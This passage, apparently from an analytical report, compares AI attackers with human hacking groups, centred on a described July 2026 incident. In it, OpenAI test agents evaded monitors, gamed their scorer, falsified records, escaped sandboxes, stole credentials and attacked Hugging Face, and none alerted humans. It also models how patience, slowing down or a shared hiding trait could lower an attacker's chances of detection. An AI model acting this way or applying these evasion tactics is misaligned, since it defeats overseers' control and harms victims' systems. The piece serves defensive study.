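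According to the system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, some of OpenAI's tests do nothing to change the signals that the model gives its monitors, while adversarial tests give the model a reason to evade those monitors. In the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being noticed, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

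OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

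That last result is hard to interpret alongside the others. Astra may have received fewer flags because it misbehaves less, or because it behaves the same but reveals less in its reasoning. The more the flags depended on reasoning, the weaker the evidence that Astra misbehaves less. Flags based on actions alone would avoid this problem.

Astra uses looped Transformers, which let a model repeat internal calculations without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside safety experts worried more about future models. They feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning.

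### When records outweigh access

Full records can make up for an AI's inside position, but only if they are intact and contain something that gives the AI away, and somebody reads them in time. In July 2026, the records were mostly intact and highly informative, but nobody read them in time to stop the attack. An employer with ordinary security logs might have done at least as well.

OpenAI has since tried to fix the delay. It says it now monitors the full runs of Astra and similar models inside the company, including their reasoning, and checks every outside use in which Astra operates tools. This should help somebody notice an attack like the one in July sooner. But the monitors are partly automatic, and the investigators' experience suggests that an AI can read all the evidence and still fail to understand what it shows.

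Whether records stay intact depends mainly on where they are stored. An agent can't easily change a log on a system it can't reach, but the July agents obtained administrator rights over some of the systems around them. So an operator can't assume a log is safe just because the agent had no permission to edit it when its run began.

A strategic AI adversary writes its own reasoning, so it would have the most influence over how much that reasoning reveals. If it stopped revealing its plans there, the operator could still examine its actions, test copies of it and halt it. But the operator would again have to decide which actions were normal, knowing little more about the agent's intentions than an employer knows about a dishonest employee's.

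## How much time do defenders have against an attacker at machine speed?

Defenders can stop an attack only if they notice it and respond before the attacker has finished. An AI attacker can work much faster than a human team, which leaves defenders less time. But it may also take far more actions, any of which could set off an alarm.

### Dwell time and breakout time

Mandiant, the Google-owned company that exposed APT1, publishes an annual report called M-Trends. The report gives the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder went undetected, for the intrusions Mandiant investigated.

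Median dwell time was 416 days in 2011, according to RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before*, and 146 days in 2015, according to Bruneau's *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report* (2016). ITWeb reported medians of 99 days from the 2017 edition of M-Trends and 101 from the 2018 edition. IT Brew's *A low dwell time reflects a high speed security landscape* (2022) gives 24 days for 2020 and 21 for the period to the end of 2021. Vumetric's *Global attacker median dwell time continues to fall* (2024) gives 16 days for 2022 and a low of 10 for 2023. The median has since risen to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

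These figures exclude undiscovered intrusions. The start dates of the longest intrusions may also be unreliable, because many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days and have probably deleted the record of the intruder's entry.

Ransomware may explain part of the long fall in dwell time. Criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment have to tell the victim, which ends the dwell time. In 2025 the attackers informed the victim in 44 per cent of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, compared with 14 per cent of all cases.

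Suppose investigators handle seven spying cases in one year, which the victims took 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 150 and 300 days to discover. The median is 80 days. The next year brings seven identical cases and six ransomware attacks, which the victims discover after 5 days, when the criminals demand money. The median drops to 20 days, although the victims of spying discovered it no sooner.

The recent rise may be the same effect in reverse. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8 per cent the year before. The median dwell time was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases involving North Korean IT workers hired under false names. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, offers a different explanation, that attackers have become better at evading defences. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the overall median how much each contributed.

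The security company CrowdStrike tracks breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to reach a second machine, in its annual reports. Breakout time measures the attacker's speed. Dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, also depends on the defenders, so an intruder can break out within minutes and still stay for months.

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group. Mandiant found that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. People can therefore make the hand-off very fast by preparing it in advance, without an AI making any decisions.

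Both companies sell defence, and alarming figures about attackers' speed help them sell it. The figures may still be right, but SANS cautions that such statistics reflect what each company happens to see.

The figures also mostly cover human attackers, since Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Even against people, discovery is usually too slow. When the median was about 101 days, Dark Reading's *Attacker Dwell Time Still Too Long, Research Shows* concluded that most organisations would have to discover intrusions at least 100 times faster, or within about a day, to prevent most successful data breaches. The 2025 median of 14 days is only about seven times faster.

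### The tempo of the Hugging Face attack

The roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered from the July 2026 attack fall between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, or about 108 hours. That is one action every 22 seconds on average, but the pace varied widely. The daily counts below come from noze, and the hourly rates allow for the incomplete first and last days.

| Day | Recovered actions | Actions per hour | Main activity |
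|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 176 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment, setting up a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Breaking into Hugging Face and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Using stolen credentials, reaching source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 79 | Taking data out, securing access, cleaning up |

The busiest day, 11 July, was a Saturday. The first and third times below come from OpenAI, and the last two from noze:

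- At 04:38 a Hugging Face server returned private files to an agent, including credentials. They were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later.
- At 16:07 agents first ran a command of their own on a Hugging Face server.
- By 17:58 they had repeated the exploit and were running code on several servers.
- By 19:53 they had full control of one of the underlying machines.
- At 22:43 a stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several clusters.

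The agents needed about 11 and a half hours to get from reading files to running code, and then less than 7 hours to become administrators. During the first period, several of them reproduced the file-reading trick, one found a second flaw that leaked a server's memory, and another checked that the command exploit would work before anyone used it. Finding a way in took most of the time, and the agents' speed only partly shortened that search.

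That gap was probably Hugging Face's best opportunity to stop the agents. If it had closed the file-reading flaw and taken the affected servers offline during those hours, the agents might never have run a command on those servers. It would also have had to replace the credentials the agents had already read.

A defender can keep dwell time short and still respond too late to a fast attacker. At Hugging Face, about 58 hours passed between the first private file and the last recovered action, so the dwell time was at most about a sixth of Mandiant's 14-day median. But the agents had administrator rights after 18 hours.

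The total of 17,600 also overstates how many actions Hugging Face could have noticed on its own machines. The agents took nearly 5,000 of the actions on 9 and 10 July, before any Hugging Face server had returned a private file, and many of those were on other companies' systems.

### A simple model of detection

Speed reduces the hours in which defenders might notice an intruder, but it doesn't reduce the number of actions that might set off an alarm. A simple formula can show how these effects compare:

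chance of being noticed = 1 − exp(−(aN + bT))

N is the number of actions the attacker takes, and T is the number of hours the attack lasts. The risk per action, a, covers alarms that the attacker's actions set off. The risk per hour, b, covers discoveries that depend on time, such as a monthly review of user accounts. The function exp(−x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x, and here it gives the chance that nobody notices anything.

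The values of a and b below and the human team are illustrative. The human team takes 2,000 actions over 1,440 hours, or 60 days. The AI takes 17,600 actions over 108 hours, as the agents did in July.

Suppose a is 0.0001 (one chance in 10,000 per action) and b is 0.001 (one in 1,000 per hour). For the human team, aN is 0.2 and bT is 1.44, which add up to 1.64, and 1 − exp(−1.64) is about 81 per cent. For the AI, aN is 1.76 and bT is 0.108, which add up to 1.868, and the same formula gives about 85 per cent.

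| Risk per action (a) | Risk per hour (b) | Human team noticed | AI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 81% | 85% |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 77% | 25% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 29% | 83% |

In the first row, the two attackers are almost equally likely to be detected, but for different reasons. The human team's risk comes mainly from the time it spends in the network, and the AI's from the number of actions it takes there. If alarms become ten times less effective, as in the second row, the AI usually escapes notice while the human team is hardly better off. Making periodic review ten times less effective instead helps only the human team. Speed therefore protects an attacker against periodic review but does little against alarms that respond to each action.

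Mandiant's figures allow a rough check on b. If the chance of discovery is the same every hour, a median of 122 days corresponds to about 0.00024 per hour. That is a quarter of the value in the first row, and it covers every way of discovering a spy. So the third row is probably closer to what espionage groups face, and in that row the AI's speed gives it no advantage.

Nobody has published how often a single action by an AI agent leads a defender to respond, so a can't be checked in the same way. The value of a may have been very low at Hugging Face, because the signals from its tools didn't lead to a prompt response. A company with that problem is closer to the second row, however many sensors it has.

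The formula also overstates the defenders' chances by treating each action as a separate chance of discovery. If a sensor misses one failed login, it will probably miss the next hundred like it. Hugging Face grouped the recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters. If each cluster counts as one chance, the AI's risk of discovery in the first row falls from 85 to 52 per cent. Reducing the human team's actions in the same proportion only lowers its risk from 81 to 78 per cent. So the AI's many actions expose it less than their number suggests, especially if most are repeats.

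### Warnings that come too late

A warning is useful only if defenders have time to act on it. Suppose an attack takes 6 hours, the first warning comes after 5, and the defenders need 24 hours to respond. They would finish 23 hours after the attacker. Even a warning in the first minute would come too late, because the response takes four times as long as the attack.

The formula can take this into account by counting only the part of the attack that leaves enough time to respond. With the values from the first row, and actions spread evenly over the attack, the chances of noticing in time are:

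| Time needed to respond | Human team noticed in time | AI noticed in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 85% |
| 24 hours | 80% | 77% |
| 72 hours | 79% | 46% |

A slow response barely matters against a human team that stays for 60 days, but defenders who wait until the end of a long weekend to respond to the AI lose almost half of their chances.

The events of 19 July at OpenAI show how much agents can do between a warning and a response. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. According to OpenAI, agents used those five and a half hours as follows:

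- By 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.
- At 15:59 they broke out of their software container and took control of the machine underneath.
- At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account, which staff deleted about eight hours later.
- At 17:34 agents captured the flag in one of the test's challenges, three minutes before the shutdown began.

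Many companies would be satisfied with a response of under six hours. Here it was too slow to prevent any of these steps, but it stopped the agents from going further.

OpenAI had responded just as quickly two weeks earlier. It opened a security incident about the compromised software store at 19:50 on 5 July and had a rebuilt copy online by 01:16 the next morning. Tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the public internet again, through a flaw OpenAI hadn't known about. Repairing the known flaws had held them back for about a day of testing. A human team would also look for another way in, but would probably take longer to find one.

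### An AI that waits

A strategic AI adversary wouldn't have to hurry. It could take a few careful actions, wait for months and act when the defenders were least prepared.

State groups already wait inside networks to avoid attention, and waiting also lets the evidence of how they got in expire. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that intruders hide on network appliances, many of which can't run ordinary security software. Mandiant reports an average dwell time of 393 days in BRICKSTORM cases, so organisations that keep logs for 90 days usually can't establish how the intruders got in.

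A state has to keep paying a human team while the team waits, whereas an AI may need only a stored credential and no running instance. On 9 July agents obtained access tokens for OpenAI's software store that were valid for a year. The tokens gave only anonymous access, and the agents failed to use them to gain administrator rights. The key that let agents regain administrator access on 19 July had stayed usable for days without any agent maintaining it.

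The July agents could also hold back deliberately, at least for a few hours. By 03:06 on 13 July they had an attack on the software store ready, but they waited for a signal from other agents and didn't use the attack until 08:46. This is weak evidence about an AI that might have to wait for months, because all the agents were still working towards a test score.

An hour in which nothing happens and nothing suspicious is left on the network shouldn't carry the same risk as an hour of intrusion, so b should be lower for an intruder that mostly waits. With the values from the first row, an intruder that takes 500 actions over a year (8,760 hours) would almost certainly be noticed, because bT alone comes to 8.76. If b is 0.00001 instead, the chance of being noticed falls to 13 per cent.

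An AI with an inside position could come close to this, since it would do its assigned work while it waited. Defenders can also be slow even when the attacker isn't patient. OpenAI, for example, took about two months to discover its agents' access to the Medicare portal.

An attacker that waits for the right moment can still lose its chance, because credentials expire, administrators repair flaws, and a developer may replace the model. Defenders can make waiting riskier by issuing credentials that last hours instead of a year, which SANS Internet Storm Center recommends for software accounts. They can also keep logs for much longer than 90 days, so that they still have evidence of an early mistake.

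### Defenders automate too

Defenders can also use software that works around the clock. There is some evidence from 2026 that this helps, most of it from companies describing their own systems.

Hugging Face says that the AI agents it used to reconstruct the July attack did in hours what would usually have taken days. The attackers had compressed and encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as investigators found after reproducing the attackers' encoding key. The speed of this reconstruction affects how fast a company can respond, because it can't cancel a stolen credential until it knows it was stolen.

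But most of this speed came after the attack. Hugging Face has since made its alerts faster too, though the person who receives one still has to wake up, understand it and decide what to switch off.

The AI defender that lost all 12 targeted machines in the *Synthetic APTs* experiment also had an early warning. Automated detection helps little unless the defender can also shut the attacker out.

Defenders can remove the delay by checking an action before it happens. In one mode of OpenAI's programming product, a second model reviews any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the July attack, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. The attacker's speed would then have mattered much less, because each action would have had to wait for approval.

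The result is promising, but OpenAI tested its own product on old records. A strategic adversary would look for a way around the reviewer, but the July agents didn't know about it and had no chance to try. Also, only an agent's operator can use the method, so Hugging Face could not have made OpenAI's agents ask for permission.

An outside victim can at least treat speed as suspicious. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends watching for machine accounts that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human". An AI could avoid such an alarm by slowing down, but that would give time-based review more chances to find it. If the AI in the first row of the model spread its 17,600 actions over 60 days, its chance of being noticed would rise from 85 to 96 per cent. Slowing down would help only if the AI also did much less, which is easier for an attacker that already knows where to look.

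An automatic response that cuts off accounts within seconds will sometimes cut off a legitimate one, and an attacker might trigger it deliberately to disrupt the company's work. Since the July attack, OpenAI has been drawing up rules on which events require escalation and who may pause or end a run. Such rules save time because staff don't have to debate these questions during an incident. On 27 June, its on-call staff had a correct alert but advised that the run could continue, so a faster alarm would not have helped.

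Repairs that defenders make before an attack need no response time. Hugging Face, for example, could have corrected the shared account's excessive rights at any point before July. noze quotes its conclusion that "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Installing software updates sooner helps less than it used to. Kutscher puts the first attacks on a flaw at an average of seven days before the release of its patch. Until a patch is available, defenders have to rely on measures that also work against unknown flaws, such as separating parts of the network and giving each account only the access it needs.

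## Do many parallel copies make an AI attacker easier or harder to detect?

An AI attacker can get more done by running many copies of itself. A human hacking team grows slowly because it has to find, train and vet skilled people. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can start a thousand instances at once, all with the same abilities.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 found one another within hours. Wijk and colleagues report that three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there, not counting files. OpenAI concludes that organisations should stop assuming the limits of human attention and coordination will hold attackers back. But each extra copy gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

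### The arithmetic of 700 copies

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the examples below use that number. The percentages for each copy are illustrative.

Suppose each of 700 copies has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a breakthrough, such as finding an unknown flaw. The chance that they all fail is 0.999^700, or about 50 per cent, so the chance of at least one breakthrough is also about 50 per cent. One may be enough, because the copy that makes it can share it with the rest.

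Now suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being noticed. The chance that all 700 escape notice is 0.99^700, or about 0.1 per cent, so defenders will almost certainly notice at least one.

But copies of one model may all escape detection for the same reason. Suppose detection depends only on whether a monitoring program can recognise how this model hides its plans, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it can. The program will then detect either all 700 copies or none, so the chance of detecting at least one stays at 1 per cent.

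| | One copy | 700 independent copies | 700 copies sharing the deciding trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breakthrough | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Chance that defenders notice at least one copy | 1% | 99.9% | 1% |

Defenders notice seven copies on average, whether the copies' chances of being noticed are independent or depend on a shared trait. If the chances are independent, defenders can expect to notice about seven each time, but if they depend on a shared trait, defenders notice none of the copies 99 times out of 100 and all of them the remaining time.

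A shared weakness can also hold the attacker back. If all 700 copies overlook the same flaw, the extra copies don't help find it. In July, for example, hundreds of agents worked on ways around the same check, which didn't exist. They still made breakthroughs, but a single agent found both the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the file-reading flaw.

Defenders do worst when the copies' chances of a breakthrough are independent but their risk of detection is shared. The attacker then has a 50 per cent chance of success and only a 1 per cent chance of discovery. This could happen if the copies search in different places but all hide in the same way. However, even a small independent risk of detection makes discovery much more likely. Suppose a shared trait has a 0.9 per cent chance of exposing every copy, and each of the 700 copies also has its own 0.1 per cent chance of a revealing accident.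 The chance that defenders notice at least one copy is then 1 − 0.991 × 0.999^700, or about 51 per cent.

A cautious attacker might therefore run fewer copies. If the copies' chances are fully independent, cutting their number to 100 lowers the risk of discovery from 99.9 to 63 per cent, but it also lowers the chance of a breakthrough from 50 to about 10 per cent.

### Which kinds of detection are independent?

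Each copy's chance of being detected can be treated as independent when detection depends on events that differ from copy to copy. For example, one copy may try a decoy password that the others never come across, or a reviewer may happen to draw its transcript in a random sample. Running more copies makes it more likely that at least one such event occurs. But the copies' risks become linked if the model has learned to recognise decoys, or if its transcripts look harmless to every reviewer.

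Copies can be treated as sharing one chance of detection when the detector is a fixed rule or an automatic monitor. If antivirus software doesn't recognise a tool, it will miss the tool on every machine where a copy uses it. The July agents all wrote openly about their plans, so a monitor that read and understood their reasoning could have caught hundreds of them. But if a later version of the model stopped writing its plans down, the same monitor might miss every copy.

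Some detection depends on the total activity of all the copies. Suppose a company's alarm goes off when one account has 10 failed logins in an hour. If 700 copies each use a different account and fail twice, no alarm goes off. Together they produce 1,400 failed logins, though, and if the company normally has 200, anyone watching the total would see that something was wrong. Hugging Face says its system flagged the July intrusion by correlating signals, which is a more elaborate way of combining evidence that may look unimportant piece by piece.

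Combining evidence is harder when the copies attack different victims. If 700 copies each attack a different company, and each company's chance of noticing is independent, at least one company will almost certainly notice. The others will benefit only if that company warns them and tells them what to look for. A developer or hosting provider that runs all the copies is much better placed to combine the evidence.

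### The outage of 4 July

The agents' combined activity had exposed them once before the attack on Hugging Face. On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test inside OpenAI gained administrator rights over Artifactory, the internal software store. Over the next eight days, they installed add-ons that let them run their own commands on it, and exchanged credentials and results through an earlier message board.

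Late on 4 July, sustained heavy traffic from the agents made Artifactory unavailable. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised file stores and the add-on programs. OpenAI took the system offline, preserved its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. It also blocked the vulnerable routes and stopped giving new research workloads the shared password.

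The outage forced OpenAI to investigate activity that it had let continue after the alert of 27 June. The agents' combined traffic caused the outage, so a rule that checked each agent separately might never have raised an alarm. A human team of ten would be unlikely to overload a company's software store just by exchanging notes.

But the investigation didn't prevent the larger attack. Once OpenAI restarted its tests, new agents broke out again and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that it had trained the research model while agents were using an earlier board. Repairing Artifactory could not remove habits the model had learned in training.

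The new agents were no quieter than the old ones, leaving millions of entries in Artifactory within two weeks. Human hackers who had crashed a server and lost their access would probably have been more careful next time. The new agents had no memory of the outage, and OpenAI had erased the messages that might have warned them. Defenders may therefore be able to catch new copies with the same alarm they used to catch earlier ones, as long as nobody has trained the model on the earlier failure or left it a note about what happened.

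One agent may have recognised that acting in large numbers made detection more likely. It considered keeping a method off the board "to avoid swarm and service patch". Wijk and colleagues think it might have feared that if other agents used the method too, people would notice and fix the flaw. They aren't certain what it meant, and they found little reasoning of this kind.

### What one captured copy reveals

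When police arrest a hacker, they can examine his computer and question him, but he may refuse to talk and may know little about his colleagues' work. His habits are also a poor guide to theirs. For example, the APT1 hacker UglyGorilla reused his name, but this didn't help Mandiant find members of the group who used other names.

Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so a weakness in one probably exists in the others. A developer that catches one copy can run the model many times in similar conditions to learn how it tends to behave, then search its own records for the same behaviour. Even without such tests, the July agents' shared habit of beginning messages in the same way helped OpenAI find their transcripts.

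Investigators can't learn everything about the other copies by examining one. Copies that have read different messages have different information, so an agent that never found the board could not have told investigators about the attack. A copy may also behave well in a test because the test doesn't recreate the circumstances that led the others to attack. In July, those circumstances were mostly impossible tasks and what other agents had written.

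Investigators may also wrongly assume that all the attackers are copies of the same model. About 5 per cent of the July attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had caught one instance of its research model and shut down only that model, the Sol agents could have continued the attack.

An outside victim learns much less from catching a copy, because it usually gets the attacker's programs and traffic but not the model's weights. Hugging Face could have used what it had learned about one copy against the others only by looking for shared tools and traffic patterns, as it would with a human group.

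### How well did the agents coordinate?

The July agents divided up work much as a large organisation might. In the attack on Hugging Face, they often specialised in "lanes", and a few coordinators assigned others to them. Before the attack, one agent had organised much of the research into deceiving the test's scorer. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work traceable to it. This suggests that the agents had influential organisers but no single commander whose removal would have stopped everyone.

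The investigators also noticed no free-riding, where members benefit from a group's work without contributing. Agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to help others.

Still, the agents wasted a lot of effort. The main organiser complained in its reasoning about "too many duplicate efforts". At least three agents apparently found ways to falsify parts of their own records before another agent published a method that became popular. Many copies with the same abilities can arrive at the same idea, so they need some way to learn that another copy has already tried it.

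To protect shared resources, agents posted "holds", which asked others to leave something alone, and "vetoes", which objected to a plan. These sometimes worked. In one case, a team had placed a modified program in Artifactory, and only one agent was supposed to change it. The program disappeared, and that agent didn't respond. A second agent had a backup but hesitated to break the rule. It announced a countdown and uploaded the backup after receiving no veto. The first agent later returned and thanked it.

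Other agents ignored the rules or followed them only in form. One agent noted that many others were violating a hold, though it kept obeying the hold itself. Another proposed a risky step and gave the rest about 40 seconds to object. A third found that somebody had changed its shared files despite its hold, so a job it had planned would run the wrong program.

Agents also had no way to verify who had written a message on the board. At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent admitted it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody had wanted. Half an hour later, agents began signing messages cryptographically. A signing agent used a secret key to sign each message and posted a matching public key so that others could check the signature. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent accepted a signed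 message without checking the signature.

A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had posted the public key, but not who that was. So even after the agents introduced signatures, a defender with access to the board might have been able to join under an invented name and post misleading instructions. There is no sign that anyone tried this in July. A human group that chooses its members carefully would be harder to infiltrate, though a more suspicious AI might also have demanded better proof of identity.

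Poor coordination seems to have slowed the agents without alerting Hugging Face or OpenAI. Identical weights don't guarantee smooth teamwork, since the July agents needed more than 70,000 messages and files and still got in one another's way. But copies of a model might sometimes coordinate without writing to one another, by independently reaching the same decision.

### Would one copy inform on the others?

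Defectors and leakers endanger any large human group, as the i-Soon leak showed. A group of 700 people would include many who might talk because of a grievance, money, fear of arrest or conscience.

More than 90 per cent of the 533 July agents active on the board at the time joined the attack on Hugging Face, although some may have done so only briefly. That rate may not hold for all copies, because only a small share of the agents that OpenAI had launched ever used the board, and most of those that did had already been looking for a way to cheat.

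At least one agent declined entirely. It found malicious datasets on Hugging Face, concluded that another agent had probably uploaded them and decided to stay away. Others set narrower limits. One refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, because it considered this manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea.

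None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered alerting people. According to the AI analyst that reviewed these cases, some agents thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. One agent that found a private key in some logs posted an urgent call for containment there, where only other agents were likely to read it.

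This silence would be very surprising if each agent had even a small, independent chance of reporting the attack. If that chance were 0.5 per cent, the probability of at least one report from the 700 attackers would be about 97 per cent (1 − 0.995^700). Either the chance was lower than that, or something the agents had in common prevented reports. The lack of an obvious reporting channel may be part of the explanation, but the agents didn't look for one, even though they searched persistently for other things.

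The search for reports relied on the same error-prone AI analysts as the rest of the investigation, so it might have missed a case. But OpenAI's own investigation would probably have found any successful warning to the company during the attack.

The July attack offers little evidence that a different model would be more willing to inform on the others. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the message board, and that one of them reproduced the method for running commands on a Hugging Face server. But both models came from the same company, so the case doesn't show how another developer's model would have reacted.

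Researchers have begun to study when AI agents report wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) cites one such paper, *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao, Bergman and Cooper, 2025). Whether an agent will report a copy of itself is a separate question, because the two may share an aim. If the aim is in the weights, defenders should expect few informers among the copies. If it comes from instructions or messages that only some copies have read, the others might still report those that have.

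Showing an honest copy the evidence could also influence it. Wijk and colleagues worried that reading the attackers' transcripts might make their own AI analysts more likely to collude with them. Researchers could test this by placing a misbehaving copy among honest ones, giving each honest copy a working way to alert a person, and varying how many of the misbehaving copy's messages it reads. Repeating the test with a different model in the misbehaving role would show whether agents are less willing to report copies of themselves.

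## What if the AI has no stable mission?

A state that pays for a hacking group usually wants the same kinds of things from it for years. Defenders who know what the state wants can guess which organisations the group will attack. An AI acting on its own might have no lasting mission, or might drop its aim before anyone has worked out what it was.

### What a sponsor's mission gives defenders

Defenders who know a hacking team's mission can identify its likely targets. Mandiant found in 2013 that the espionage group APT1 targeted industries that China considered strategic, including four of the seven that its five-year plan had marked for growth. A company in one of those industries therefore had reason to look for intruders before it saw any sign of them.

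Suppose a country has 10,000 companies, and a hacking group directs 80 per cent of its attacks at the 100 whose technology its sponsor wants. A security agency that watches those 100 companies covers 80 per cent of the attacks. If the group chose its victims at random, watching 100 companies would cover 1 per cent.

Knowing a group's mission also helps analysts reason about its motives. Sandworm, which carries out sabotage for Russia's GRU, attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics about two months after the International Olympic Committee banned the Russian team over doping. The ban gave Russia an obvious motive, while the North Korean group Lazarus had none like it, which is partly why Kaspersky's researchers stopped blaming Lazarus for the attack.

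A sponsor that fears exposure may restrain its hackers. Spies who crash a victim's machines draw attention and lose a source of information, so espionage groups usually avoid causing damage. Sabotage is harder to hide, but Sandworm's forged clues at the Olympics suggest that Russia still wanted to avoid blame. This restraint sometimes fails. In 2017 Sandworm spread a destructive program called NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software, and it damaged companies around the world, including some in Russia.

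Some human hackers also have aims of their own. FireEye reported in 2019 that the Chinese group APT41 spied for the state and also attacked video game companies for private profit. A game company that considered only the Chinese government's interests would have underestimated its risk of attack. But greed is a steady and familiar motive, so analysts could add it to their model of the group.

### Four ways an AI's aims can differ from a mission

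| What is different about the aim | Example | Problem for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| It varies between instances | Two copies read different messages, and only one joins an attack | One copy's motive says little about the other's |
| It drifts within a run | An agent with instructions to cut emissions starts chasing profit | Early behaviour is a poor guide to later behaviour |
| It ends with the episode | An agent wants only to pass its current test | There is no long-term plan to discover, but the next agent may start the same attack |
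| Training never intended it | A model learns to fake success because training rewarded it for claiming success | Nobody knows at first what the aim is |

An aim that an AI acquired by accident in training may be as stable as a state's. Defenders can infer the aim from the model's behaviour, much as analysts infer a sponsor's interests from the victims its hackers choose. Aims that vary, drift or expire are harder to infer, because what defenders learn about one run may not apply to the next.

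An AI's aims can differ in several of these ways at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 aimed to cheat on their test, which OpenAI never intended, and for most of them the goal of passing it presumably ended with the run.

### Why it matters whether an aim outlasts the episode

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that a model would need an aim that reaches beyond the episode to behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He uses "episode" to mean the period whose results training rewards or punishes, which may be longer or shorter than one run.

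A model whose only goal is the highest possible score on today's test may cheat, but it has no reason to accept a lower score today to act freely next month. It also has no reason to avoid retraining tomorrow, because that can't change today's score.

Now suppose the model has a goal that will take years to achieve. Retraining might remove that goal, so the model has a reason to wait and behave well while its developer is watching. Carlsmith adds that the model must understand that it is in training and expect its good behaviour to help it gain power later. His personal estimate of the chance of this outcome was about 25 per cent for capable, goal-directed models trained by ordinary methods.

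Defenders have a better chance of noticing an AI whose goal covers only the current episode, because it has to act before the episode ends. An AI with a longer-term goal can go months without doing anything suspicious.

### Are a model's failures consistent or random?

If an AI steadily pursues the wrong aim, its failures should look alike from one attempt to the next. An erratic AI's failures should vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their error into two parts:

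error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For example, suppose two models each write a program many times, and every version goes through the same four tests. The first model always fails the same test. The second fails one test at random each time. Both fail a quarter of the tests, so both have an error of 0.25. The first model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model passes each test 75 per cent of the time, so its bias² is 0.25², or 0.0625, and its variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. Its error-incoherence is 0.1875 ÷ 0.25, or 75 per cent.

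Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Qwen3 model, all released in 2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, normally with at least 30 attempts at each. Failures became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on a single question, the longer half of a model's attempts was more erratic than the shorter half, although about equally accurate.

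Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to find the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

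Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause something like an industrial accident, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Critics doubt that the experiments support this. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper confuses its technical measure with the ordinary meaning of "incoherence". One of the paper's researchers agreed in a reply that the word had caused confusion. The study compared separate attempts at the same task. It did not measure whether a model's errors agree with one another within one attempt, although a long intrusion by a single instance depends on consistency within that attempt.

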